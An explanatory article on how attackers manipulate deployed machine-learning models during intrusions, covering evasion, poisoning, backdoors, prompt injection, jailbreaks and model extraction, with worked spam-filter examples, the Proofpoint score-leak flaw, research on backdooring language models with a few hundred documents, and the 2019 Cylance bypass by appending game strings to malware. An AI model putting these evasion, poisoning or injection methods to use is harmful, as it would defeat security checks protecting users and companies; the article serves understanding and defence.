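# Manipulating deployed AI models to break into computer systems

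## Where machine-learning models stand in the path of an intrusion

People who break into computer systems now often encounter a machine-learning model, a program that learned its behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter scores the message they send, and an antivirus model scores the attached file. A face check compares their selfie with an identity card. An AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act) may read an email they send and hold the passwords they want. Manipulating a deployed model means making it err in the attacker's favour or follow the attacker's instructions, in order to break into a system.

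Attackers have tried to evade machine-learning filters for about as long as the filters have existed. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) dates the first explorations of machine learning for intrusion detection to 1999. It describes spam filtering as an arms race in which spammers change their messages when a campaign stops working, the filter's operators update it, and the spammers change their messages again. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. It centers on the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output while the input still does what the attacker needs.

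### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages. Most later models of these stages build on the Cyber Kill Chain, which analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed in 2011. Kaloudi and Li explain its seven stages in *The AI-Based Cyber Threat Landscape*. During reconnaissance, the attacker picks a target and studies it. During weaponization, the attacker builds the harmful file or message. Delivery brings it to the target, exploitation runs it there, and installation gives the attacker lasting remote access. The attacker then opens a command-and-control channel to steer the compromised machine from outside, and finally acts on the objective, which may be theft, extortion or sabotage. Kaloudi and Li group delivery, exploitation and installation under the name "intrusion" because those steps give an outsider access.

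Initial access is the stage when an attacker first gets into the target's systems. The term comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics (what the attacker wants at a given moment) and techniques (ways of achieving it). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks in the October release. Initial access is one of the tactics, and its familiar techniques include phishing, using stolen passwords and attacking unpatched servers that face the internet.

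In an older review, *The Emerging Threat of Ai-driven Cyber Attacks*, Guembe, Azeta and colleagues (2022) call this part of an intrusion the "access and penetration" stage and include "AI-model manipulation" among its attacks. They describe attackers rewording spam to get it past a filter, corrupting the data a model learns from, and crafting adversarial examples, whose small changes cause a deep neural network to make a wrong prediction. The long review gives these attacks one paragraph, which groups them together even though they require very different things of the attacker. Anyone can send a reworded email to a filter, but corrupting the filter's training data requires some way to reach that data.

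Guembe and colleagues credit their version of the kill chain to Kaloudi and Li, but the two versions differ. Guembe and colleagues include an access-and-penetration stage, which they label "AI-aided". Kaloudi and Li's earlier survey has no such stage and uses that label for weaponization. Kaloudi and Li also deliberately left out most model manipulation. Their subject was AI as a weapon, so they discarded 21 candidate papers and kept those in which the attack itself learns.

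The best-known figure in the review by Guembe and colleagues is that 56% of AI-driven attack techniques fall in the access-and-penetration stage. This is a share of the techniques they found in 46 papers, selected from 936 search results, and not a share of observed attacks. They appear to count each algorithm as a separate technique. Their table for the stage has 19 entries, none of which is labelled as model manipulation. Eight are programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to tell people from software, and seven come from a single study that tried seven algorithms for recovering passwords from keystrokes. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how often researchers publish CAPTCHA solvers.

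### Fooling a model, using a model, and breaking the software around it

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) separates attacks using AI from attacks abusing AI, which differ in what goes wrong on the defender's side. CAPTCHA solvers and password guessers use AI as a tool. PassGAN, a password guesser trained on leaked passwords, matched 24.2% of some 43 million unique passwords from a LinkedIn breach, according to Guembe and colleagues. A login page that accepts one of those guesses is working correctly, because the password is right, and the page doesn't need to use a model at all. A second login factor would stop the guesser but wouldn't keep a malware detector from mistaking a harmful program for a harmless one.

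An attack can use one model as a weapon and have another as its target. In MalGAN, a system that Hu and Tan built to disguise malware, one network alters malware samples and another imitates the detector under attack. The imitation guides the alterations until the samples pass. Kaloudi and Li file MalGAN under "adversarial training", a term that now usually means defending a model by training it on attacked inputs. The break-in depends on the detector's error, and the file would get through just as well if a person had designed the changes by hand.

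Attacks on the software around a model can also be confused with attacks on the model itself. Schröer and colleagues stress that a model is only one part of an AI system. ChatGPT, for instance, consists of a language model and programs that prepare the input, run safety checks and format the answer. Such software has ordinary security bugs, which an attacker can exploit without any error by the model. For example, some common formats for saving a trained model, including Python's pickle, can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. An attacker who persuades an engineer to load a file with malicious code in it has broken in through the file format, however good the model is and even if the file contains no model.

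Some cases are borderline examples of model manipulation. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, containing over 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores also let strangers write to them. PromptRiskDB's *Evade AI Model* includes the case, reproducing a record from ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. The exposure was a misconfiguration. If an intruder used it to replace a model with a doctored copy and then bypassed the protection that model provided, the bypass would be model manipulation.

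### Filters, verifiers and agents

What an attacker gains by fooling a model depends on how the system uses the model's output, and deployed systems use it in one of three ways.

Spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors block only what they flag, so an attacker needs them to classify something harmful as harmless. Evading the filter does not by itself give the attacker access. Someone still has to click on a phishing email that reaches the inbox, and a file that passes the scanner still has to run. This is one reason authors disagree about which stage of an intrusion these attacks belong to. Guembe and colleagues list detector-evading malware under delivery, as do Kaloudi and Li, while Schröer and colleagues discuss MalGAN under weaponization.

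A face or voice check refuses everyone except the person it recognises. If it wrongly accepts an attacker, the system opens the account, so the error itself gives the attacker access. The ATLAS record for "Evade AI Model" reflects the difference between this and evading virus detection. It lists the technique under initial access, defense evasion and impact, but describes evading virus detection as a step towards a traditional cyberattack. Its sentence about initial access concerns fake faces shown to biometric authentication.

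An agent reads text from outside, such as emails, web pages or bug reports, and has permission to send messages, run commands or open files. An attacker can plant an instruction in that text to make the agent take an action. The model does not have to misclassify anything for this to work, since it can process the instruction correctly and then carry it out. The agent's permissions limit the damage, so the same weakness matters far more in an assistant that can read a company's files than in a chatbot without tools.

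### The categories of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. Schröer and colleagues use the term for everything from deliberate typos to algorithms that exploit a network's gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each number in the input changed slightly. Evasion requires the least of the attacker, who needs only a way to submit inputs, and every filter or verifier has to accept inputs from strangers.

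Poisoning takes place earlier, when the attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later makes errors that favour the attacker. In an example from Schröer and colleagues, mutated variants of malware enter the training set of a malware classifier, which then misclassifies malware as legitimate software. Cruder poisoning makes a model useless, which suits a saboteur better than an intruder because operators will notice when, for example, a spam filter stops working.

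A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, so the model does well in ordinary tests but fails when the attacker wants it to. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data. Mirsky and colleagues describe two other ways: tampering with the code that trains the model, for example in an open-source library, and tampering with the finished model's parameters.

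In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through an email, a web page or a file rather than directly from the attacker. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside document as one sequence of words, with no reliable boundary separating instructions from other text. Schröer and colleagues point out that older spam detectors and image classifiers don't have this weakness because they take no instructions.

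A jailbreak is a request framed so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Writers often use the term as a synonym for prompt injection. Schröer and colleagues object to this usage because a jailbreak makes the model violate an explicit safety rule, whereas an injection triggers unintended behaviour that may break no rule. For intrusions, it is more useful to ask who the attacker is. In an indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the person or company that the agent serves. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user and the victim is a third party, perhaps a company whose network the user wants to break into. A jailbroken model is both manipulated and used as a tool, so it falls on both sides of the distinction that Mirsky and colleagues make.

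Finally, model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers. It helps an intruder prepare but does not itself give access to a system. With a copy, the intruder can try thousands of attack variants offline without setting off the defender's alarms.

These categories follow what the attacker does, unlike those in the standard reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). That taxonomy, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Within each, the index groups attacks by the property they violate: availability (the system works when people need it), integrity (its output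 is right) or privacy. The index also has headings for supply-chain attacks and, for generative AI, misuse.

| Attack | What the attacker does | When | Main headings in the NIST index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input | After deployment | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data | During training | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor | Plants a behaviour and later supplies its trigger | During training, then after deployment | Integrity; for generative AI also privacy |
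| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in text the model reads | After deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| Jailbreak | Reframes a forbidden request | After deployment | No entry of its own; prompt injection is the sole entry under misuse |
| Model extraction | Copies the model from its answers | After deployment | Privacy |

NIST's classification works well for protecting a model but is less useful for tracing a break-in. Its "integrity" heading covers both an antivirus bypass and a misread road sign, and one attack can appear under several headings. The entry closest to an intrusion through an agent, "compromising connected resources", is listed under privacy.

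ATLAS describes attacks from the intruder's perspective, with tactics and techniques modeled on ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. It has grown quickly since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the April 2026 updates concluded a phase of work that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, with agents as one focus. Releases are now monthly. ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Evade AI Model" is graded "realized", and its record includes real incidents.

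PromptRiskDB's copy of that record has 17 cases, of which 12 are exercises by researchers or security teams and five are incidents. Five of the exercises targeted filters for mail, malware or network traffic. Among the incidents, three concern identity checks, one concerns phishing pages, and one is a piece of malware called Skynet, which Check Point Research found in June 2025. Skynet contained a prompt injection, apparently meant for language models that analyse suspicious files, but it failed on the models that Check Point tried. The record includes plenty of research on filters, but the people who made money did so by fooling identity checks. I would not rely on these proportions, though, because identity fraud leaves bank transfers and court cases behind, while a company whose malware filter missed something may never find out why.

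### Adversarial examples, in numbers and in files

The usual formal definition of an adversarial example starts from a model *f* and an input *x*, written as a list of numbers. One looks for the smallest change *z* for which the output on *x* + *z* differs from the output on *x*:

minimise ‖*z*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *z*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here ‖*z*‖ is a measure of the size of the change, such as its geometric length. An attacker who needs a particular answer *t*, for example "this is the account holder", replaces the condition with *f*(*x* + *z*) = *t*.

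A toy malware detector illustrates the search for the smallest change that evades detection. Suppose it gives a file 3 points for every function it imports that can write into another program's memory and 4 points for every encrypted section, and flags any file with 5 points or more. A file with one such import and three encrypted sections is *x* = (1, 3) and scores 15, which is 10 above the threshold. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weight vector (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so each unit of movement in the opposite direction removes 5 points, and the file has to move 2 units. The change is *z* = (−1.2, −1.6). The new point (−0.2, 1.4) scores exactly 5, and any further movement in the same direction takes it below the threshold. A neural network has no such formula, but an attacker who knows its gradients can use them to approach the boundary in many small steps.

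No file can have minus 0.2 imports and 1.4 encrypted sections. Those values were calculated in feature space, the space of the numbers that a model receives. Intruders have to work in problem space, the space of the real objects (files, web pages, network traffic) from which those numbers are computed. If φ is the program that turns a file *p* into its features, the malware author needs an edit *T* such that *f*(φ(*T*(*p*))) is "harmless" and *T*(*p*) still runs and does its damage. If the author deleted all three encrypted sections, the score would fall to 3 and the detector would classify the file as harmless, but the malware would no longer run if its working code was in those sections. Adding material that never runs is usually safer, provided that the detector treats some features as evidence that a file is harmless.

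Finding the smallest change, as the definition requires, also matters less to an intruder than to a researcher. The requirement makes sense for photographs, because a person looking at the picture would miss a small change. Nobody looks at a program file that way, and a malware author can double its length if the result works. A result in feature space can therefore overstate the threat if it relies on a file that nobody could build, or understate it if it covers only small changes when the attacker is free to make large ones.

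The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and can compute its gradients. Mirsky and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice but useful as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows the model's task and the general kind of features it uses, such as whether a malware detector inspects a file without running it or watches it run. The attacker may also be able to submit files and see the verdicts. Grey-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, find adversarial examples that fool it, and try them on the real target. Such transfer attacks often succeed because models that learn the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes.

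In 2021 a machine-learning team at the antivirus company Kaspersky tried to evade one of the company's own malware detectors. The product computed the features on the customer's computer and sent them to Kaspersky's servers, where the model ran, so an outsider could study the features but not the model. According to Schröer and colleagues, the team queried the detector, built a substitute model from its verdicts, and designed malware to evade the substitute. Most of the altered files then evaded the real detector, according to the ATLAS record that PromptRiskDB reproduces. The attackers had only the features and the detector's verdicts, a setting that the record calls grey-box and Schröer and colleagues call black-box.

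## Spam filters: evasion, copying and corrupted training data

Spammers and researchers have tried evasion, model extraction and poisoning on spam filters, which makes the three attacks easy to compare on one kind of system. Attacks on filters from the early 2000s are simple enough to work out by hand. Many early filters, including SpamAssassin, SpamBayes and Bogofilter, were based on naive Bayes, which compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

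### Evasion with innocent words

A naive Bayes filter learns from messages that people have already sorted. For each word, it divides the share of spam that contains the word by the share of legitimate mail that contains it. The result is the word's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means that the word is ten times as common in spam, and a ratio of 0.2 means that it is five times as common in legitimate mail. To score a new message, the filter takes the prior odds (how much spam arrives for each legitimate message) and multiplies them by the ratio of every word it finds:

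odds of spam = prior odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

The method is called "naive" because the multiplication treats the words as independent evidence, although words such as "bank" and "account" tend to occur together.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are even, and that a message contains two spam words with ratios of 10 and 20. The odds that the message is spam are then 200 to 1, a probability of 0.995, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocks it. The spammer then adds three words that are common in legitimate mail, with ratios of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2. Together they divide the odds by 100, which leaves odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. The message now reaches the inbox with both spam words still in it.

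If the filter works with logarithms, it adds instead of multiplying. The two spam words contribute 2.3 and 3.0 points, the innocent words subtract 1.6, 1.4 and 1.6, and the filter blocks anything above 2.2. The filter compares a weighted sum with a threshold, like the toy malware detector in the previous section, but some of its weights are negative. A spammer can therefore lower the score by adding innocent words, and the advertisement still works.

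Spammers can also hide the added words from the recipient. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer put a list of reputable web domains in an earlier copy, hoping the filter would count them in the message's favour while the recipient saw only the advertisement.

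### Evasion as a research problem

Spammers were already padding their messages when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest into a formal game between a classifier and an adversary. Every change to a message costs the adversary something. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it no longer sells the product has gained nothing by getting it delivered. The adversary therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth:

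minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total drop in log odds ≥ gap

The gap between the message's log odds and the threshold is 5.3 − 2.2 = 3.1 points in the example. Suppose adding a word costs the spammer 1 unit, and deleting the product's name, which is the word with the ratio of 20, costs 5. Deleting the name lowers the score by only 3.0, which isn't enough. Adding the two innocent words with ratios of 0.2 lowers it by 3.2 and costs 2 units, so this is the cheapest disguise and the third innocent word was unnecessary. A spammer who earns less than 2 units from a delivered message would not disguise it.

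Dalvi and colleagues look for the change that burdens the attacker least. This suits an intruder better than the usual definition of an adversarial example, which minimises the size of the change. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. They therefore round the scores, which lets a standard algorithm find a close approximation.

The defender can then calculate which disguise a rational spammer would choose and adjust the filter to expect it. In experiments on spam, Dalvi and colleagues found that such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But their analysis mostly stops after one move by each side, because calculating a stable outcome for the whole game is intractable in general. It also assumes that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows every probability the filter has learned, which they acknowledge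 is unlikely in practice.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge of the classifier and studied how they could reverse-engineer it. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured the danger to real filters. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users who had volunteered, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through.

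| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the message look more like spam | Makes the message look more like spam |
| Common words in news, books, speech or online discussions | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more common in those texts than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| By sending test messages to the filter | About 30 | About 30 |

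Adding random words backfired because so many spammers already did it that random words had become a sign of spam. Common words worked poorly because they appear in both spam and legitimate mail. Choosing words by comparing public collections of ordinary English with an archive of spam worked much better and required no access to the filter.

A spammer with a mailbox behind the filter can see which messages arrive. The spammer could start with a message that the filter passed and change it one word at a time until the filter blocked it. That message is only just spam, so any single word that gets it through again must be one the filter counts as innocent. The spammer can test a whole dictionary this way, but Lowd and Meek caution that an attacker may not always have such a mailbox.

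Their results also show that a more accurate filter isn't necessarily harder to evade. When both filters wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied heavily on a few words. Adding the word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail provided 63% of the drop in spam score that the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Spammers working from public word lists mostly failed to find the strongest words and needed more words against this filter than against naive Bayes. The filter lost this advantage once spammers could query it.

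These papers came almost a decade before the best-known work on adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) dates attacks on neural image classifiers to 2013 and places Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek in the field's earlier history. When those earlier papers appeared, most practical classifiers were linear, meaning that a given word always moved the score by the same amount. The later work on neural networks disproved some researchers' belief that the attacks exploited a weakness of such simple models and that complex, non-linear ones would be much harder to fool.

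### Copying a filter from its scores

Lowd and Meek's spammer learns only whether the filter blocked each test message. If the filter also shows its score, the spammer can measure a word's weight directly. In the worked example, the original message has a log score of 5.3. If the spammer adds one word and the score falls to 3.7, that word has a weight of −1.6. The spammer doesn't need to find a borderline message first, and can use a large collection of messages and their scores to train a copy of the filter.

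Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial product that screens companies' incoming mail, exposed such scores in the email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide from the reader. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker who collected the scores could build a "copy-cat" model and learn from it how to write emails that scored better, with the goal of delivering malicious ones. The entry covers versions of the product through 8 September 2019. Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610 · Proofpoint · Proofpoint Email Protection* (2020) credits the discovery to Nick Landers and one other person.

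Outsiders don't normally see the headers of mail that arrives at a company, but bounce messages could reveal them. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter could score the email and pass it to the company's mail server, which then returned it to the sender with the scores attached. The sender could repeat this with other messages and didn't need an account at the company.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) confirms that the problem affected all versions of Email Protection but rates its severity as low. The researchers had modelled a spam engine called MLX, which most customers used alongside a newer engine. Proofpoint says the newer engine updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy built from a batch of collected scores would not match it. This is the company's best argument, since an attacker who copies a model needs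 the original to stay roughly the same for a while, but it does not apply to the minority of customers who relied on MLX alone.

Other parts of the response are weaker. Proofpoint points out that the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block mail. It could still guide an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final score, and Proofpoint gives no figures on how closely the two agree. Proofpoint also says that MLX only detected spam and that the company's separate protection against targeted attacks was unaffected. That limits what an intruder could gain, because malware that got past the spam engine would still face other checks.

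Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10, and Positive Technologies lists it as 4.3, or medium, under an older version of the same rating system. Both ratings count a limited loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so they cover the leak of the filter's scores but not the malicious email that an attacker might later get past the filter. Proofpoint's rating also indicates that working exploit code existed, but its response mentions no case of criminals using it.

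Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached a server that would bounce it. They could also remove the score header without affecting how well the product worked. In May 2018, Bursztein had already advised developers to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to avoid returning confidence values. He also suggested limiting how often anyone can test a system and combining several kinds of detection, so that a message has to fool all of them. Hiding the scores slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Kaspersky's researchers built their substitute for the company's malware detector using only its verdicts.

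### Corrupting what the filter learns

Frequent retraining makes a filter harder to evade and to copy. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that retraining worked well against spam with innocent words added, especially when they gave recent messages extra weight. But retraining requires a steady supply of new examples, and an attacker who can add to them can change the filter. Many of the examples come from strangers' mail and from users who click "spam" or "not spam".

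In the example, the word with a ratio of 20 occurs in 5% of spam and in 5 of the 2,000 legitimate messages in the training data, or 0.25%. A spammer who controls some mailboxes can send them 100 spam messages containing the word and report them all as legitimate. After the next retraining, the word occurs in 105 of the 2,100 messages labelled legitimate, or 5%. Its ratio has fallen from 20 to 1, so it no longer counts against a message. The original email, with no innocent words added, now has odds of 10 to 1 and a probability of 0.91, just above the threshold. The spammer now needs to add only one innocent word to get it through, instead of two. If the falsely reported messages had also contained the other spam word, the spammer might not need to add any.

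*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker was weaker than the one in the example and could not mislabel anything. The attacker sent emails full of words from ordinary correspondence, and the victim correctly labeled them as spam and trained the filter on them. The filter then started to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail.

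SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some smoothing for rare words, the score is

*P*(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / [*N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub>*N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*)]

where *N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are the numbers of those that contain the word. Imagine a mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word that occurs in 40 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.11. If 100 attack emails contain the word, it occurs in 105 of 5,100 spam messages and its score rises to 0.72. The attacker can do this to tens of thousands of words at once, because one email can hold an entire dictionary.

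Nelson and colleagues found that the best dictionary was a list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups, which included slang and common misspellings. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an administrator who looked at message sizes would notice them.

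The researchers also tried a focused attack, which makes the filter block one particular message. Their example is a company that wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client. An intruder might similarly want to block a security warning. The attacker has to guess some of the words in the message. With 300 attack emails in a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, though the test had only 20 targets.

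Nelson and colleagues expected that if a poisoned filter kept blocking legitimate mail, users would turn it off or start searching their spam folders, and would see the attacker's spam either way. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) had already described an experiment in which poisoning made a filter block more legitimate mail. An intruder who wants one phishing email to arrive unnoticed would do better to corrupt the filter so that it lets such mail through, as in the example. Nelson and colleagues say that this could be more powerful, but it requires spam to enter the training data with the label "legitimate".

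They tested two defences. The first trains a small filter with and without each new email and discards the email if it makes the filter noticeably worse. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary email and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, because an email designed to block one future message has little effect on how the filter classifies messages already in the mailbox. The second defence moves the filter's thresholds to fit the corrupted scores. It stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but nearly all spam was labelled "unsure", so users would still have had to sort it.

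Spammers have tried using false reports against Gmail's filter, as in the worked example. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Because Bursztein had access to the reports, his account is good evidence that criminals consider poisoning worth the effort. It is weaker evidence that poisoning works, because he gives neither the number of reports nor their effect on the filter.

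Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. If each account's reports counted only once, the spammer in the example would need 100 accounts, which they could probably afford because criminals sell accounts in bulk. He also advises developers to compare each new version of a filter with the previous one on the same mail before deploying it, and to check that the new version correctly classifies a fixed, carefully chosen set of attacks and normal messages. The check against the fixed set would catch a broad shift in the filter but could miss a change that affects only a few messages unlike any in the set.

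### From word counts to language models

Gmail's size also offers some protection, because the attacker has to corrupt a fixed share of the training data, which takes more false reports when there is more genuine mail. If the training data in the example held 2 million legitimate messages instead of 2,000, and the word still appeared in 0.25% of them, 100 false reports would lower the word's ratio only from 20 to 19.6. The spammer would need around 100,000 false reports to neutralise the word.

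Dilution protects words that genuine mail contains, but it does much less against a made-up word that occurs only in the attacker's messages. If SpamBayes trains on 100 messages that contain such a word, all labelled legitimate, the formula above gives the word a score of 0 however much other mail there is, because none of that mail contains the word. A backdoor trigger in a language model is similar, but a language model is far more complicated than a table of word counts and may not behave the same way.

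Earlier research on backdoors in language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that even 0.1% would be a vast amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text.

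Each corrupted document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the model's output by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because the attacker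 needs about the same number of documents while developers collect text from more places. They suggest that larger models may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by learning more from each example.

The researchers had models write gibberish on command because they could measure this behaviour without further training, but it is of little use for breaking into anything. In a second set of experiments, closer to what an intruder might want, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, additional training to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public interface. An attacker would need access to the data for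 this later stage of training. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but say researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of tampering with public web pages.

Attacks through web text face a different obstacle, which is that later training may remove the backdoor. After the initial training on web text, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this. In a separate experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the corrupted text, and they could not explain why. They also did not determine whether 250 documents would be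 enough for a more complex behaviour, such as making an AI agent act maliciously in one particular situation.

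## The Cylance antivirus bypass of 2019

Adding innocent words works on program files as well as on email. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber took text from a video game, attached it to known malware, and got most of the malware past the antivirus product CylancePROTECT. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the method. Cylance had built its business on the product's machine-learning model, and BlackBerry acquired the company that year for $1.4 billion, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

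### How a static classifier scores a file

CylancePROTECT contained a static malware classifier, a model that estimates whether a program is malicious from its file, without running it. A parser reads the file and measures its features, and the model combines them into a score. In a Windows program, these features can come from the header, which holds the information Windows needs to load the program; the sections, which hold code and data; and the import table, which lists the operating system functions the program uses. The parser can also record the file's size, its date stamp, its strings (readable text such as menu labels and error messages) and how random its contents look, since encrypted code looks random.

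Traditional antivirus products rely on signatures, pieces of code or text that identify malware someone has already analysed. A learned model can also flag files that nobody has analysed. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) found that changing a few bytes or importing random functions could fool leading antivirus products, while learned models were harder to fool. Ashkenazy and Zini found Cylance's model similarly robust. They changed one byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and the product still scored it −852 on a scale from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). They estimated that more than half of competing products would have missed the altered file.

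They then reverse-engineered the product. The engine reduced each file to 7,000 features. For example, it looked up which of 3,523 date ranges the file's date stamp fell into and raised or lowered certain feature values accordingly. Three matrix multiplications turned these features into 256 values, then another 256, and finally a single score. After each multiplication, the engine applied a function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

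Cylance had encrypted the model, but the researchers could use it without decrypting it. They wrote a small program that called the product's scoring function, and its scores matched those in the product's log. This let them score any file as often as they liked without alerting Cylance. Cylance shipped its model to every customer, whereas the Kaspersky detector described earlier ran on Kaspersky's servers. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) point out that antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can get a copy to study.

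### From an exception list to a shortcut

A second mechanism in the product could override the model's score. It compared each file with a few dozen stored profiles of program families, and if the file was close enough to one, the product used that profile's verdict. Ashkenazy and Zini supposed that Cylance had added this list of exceptions to correct the main model's mistakes, including false alarms about legitimate software. They considered disguising malware to match a trusted profile but dropped the idea because a match depended on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change.

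The main model was easier to attack. The engine checked every string it found in a file against a large table, and each match changed some of the feature values. Anyone can add strings to a file, but the table held only hashes (short codes computed from the strings), so the researchers couldn't read which strings made a file look safer.

The researchers noticed that one profile in the exception list was named after an online game. They reasoned that if the model had once flagged the game by mistake, Cylance might have added the exception and later retrained the model to classify the game correctly. That retraining could have left the model biased towards the game's strings. They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings from its main program and attached them to the altered Mimikatz, whose score rose from −852 to 999. They later kept only the strings that appeared in the model's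 table, which cut the addition to 60 kilobytes.

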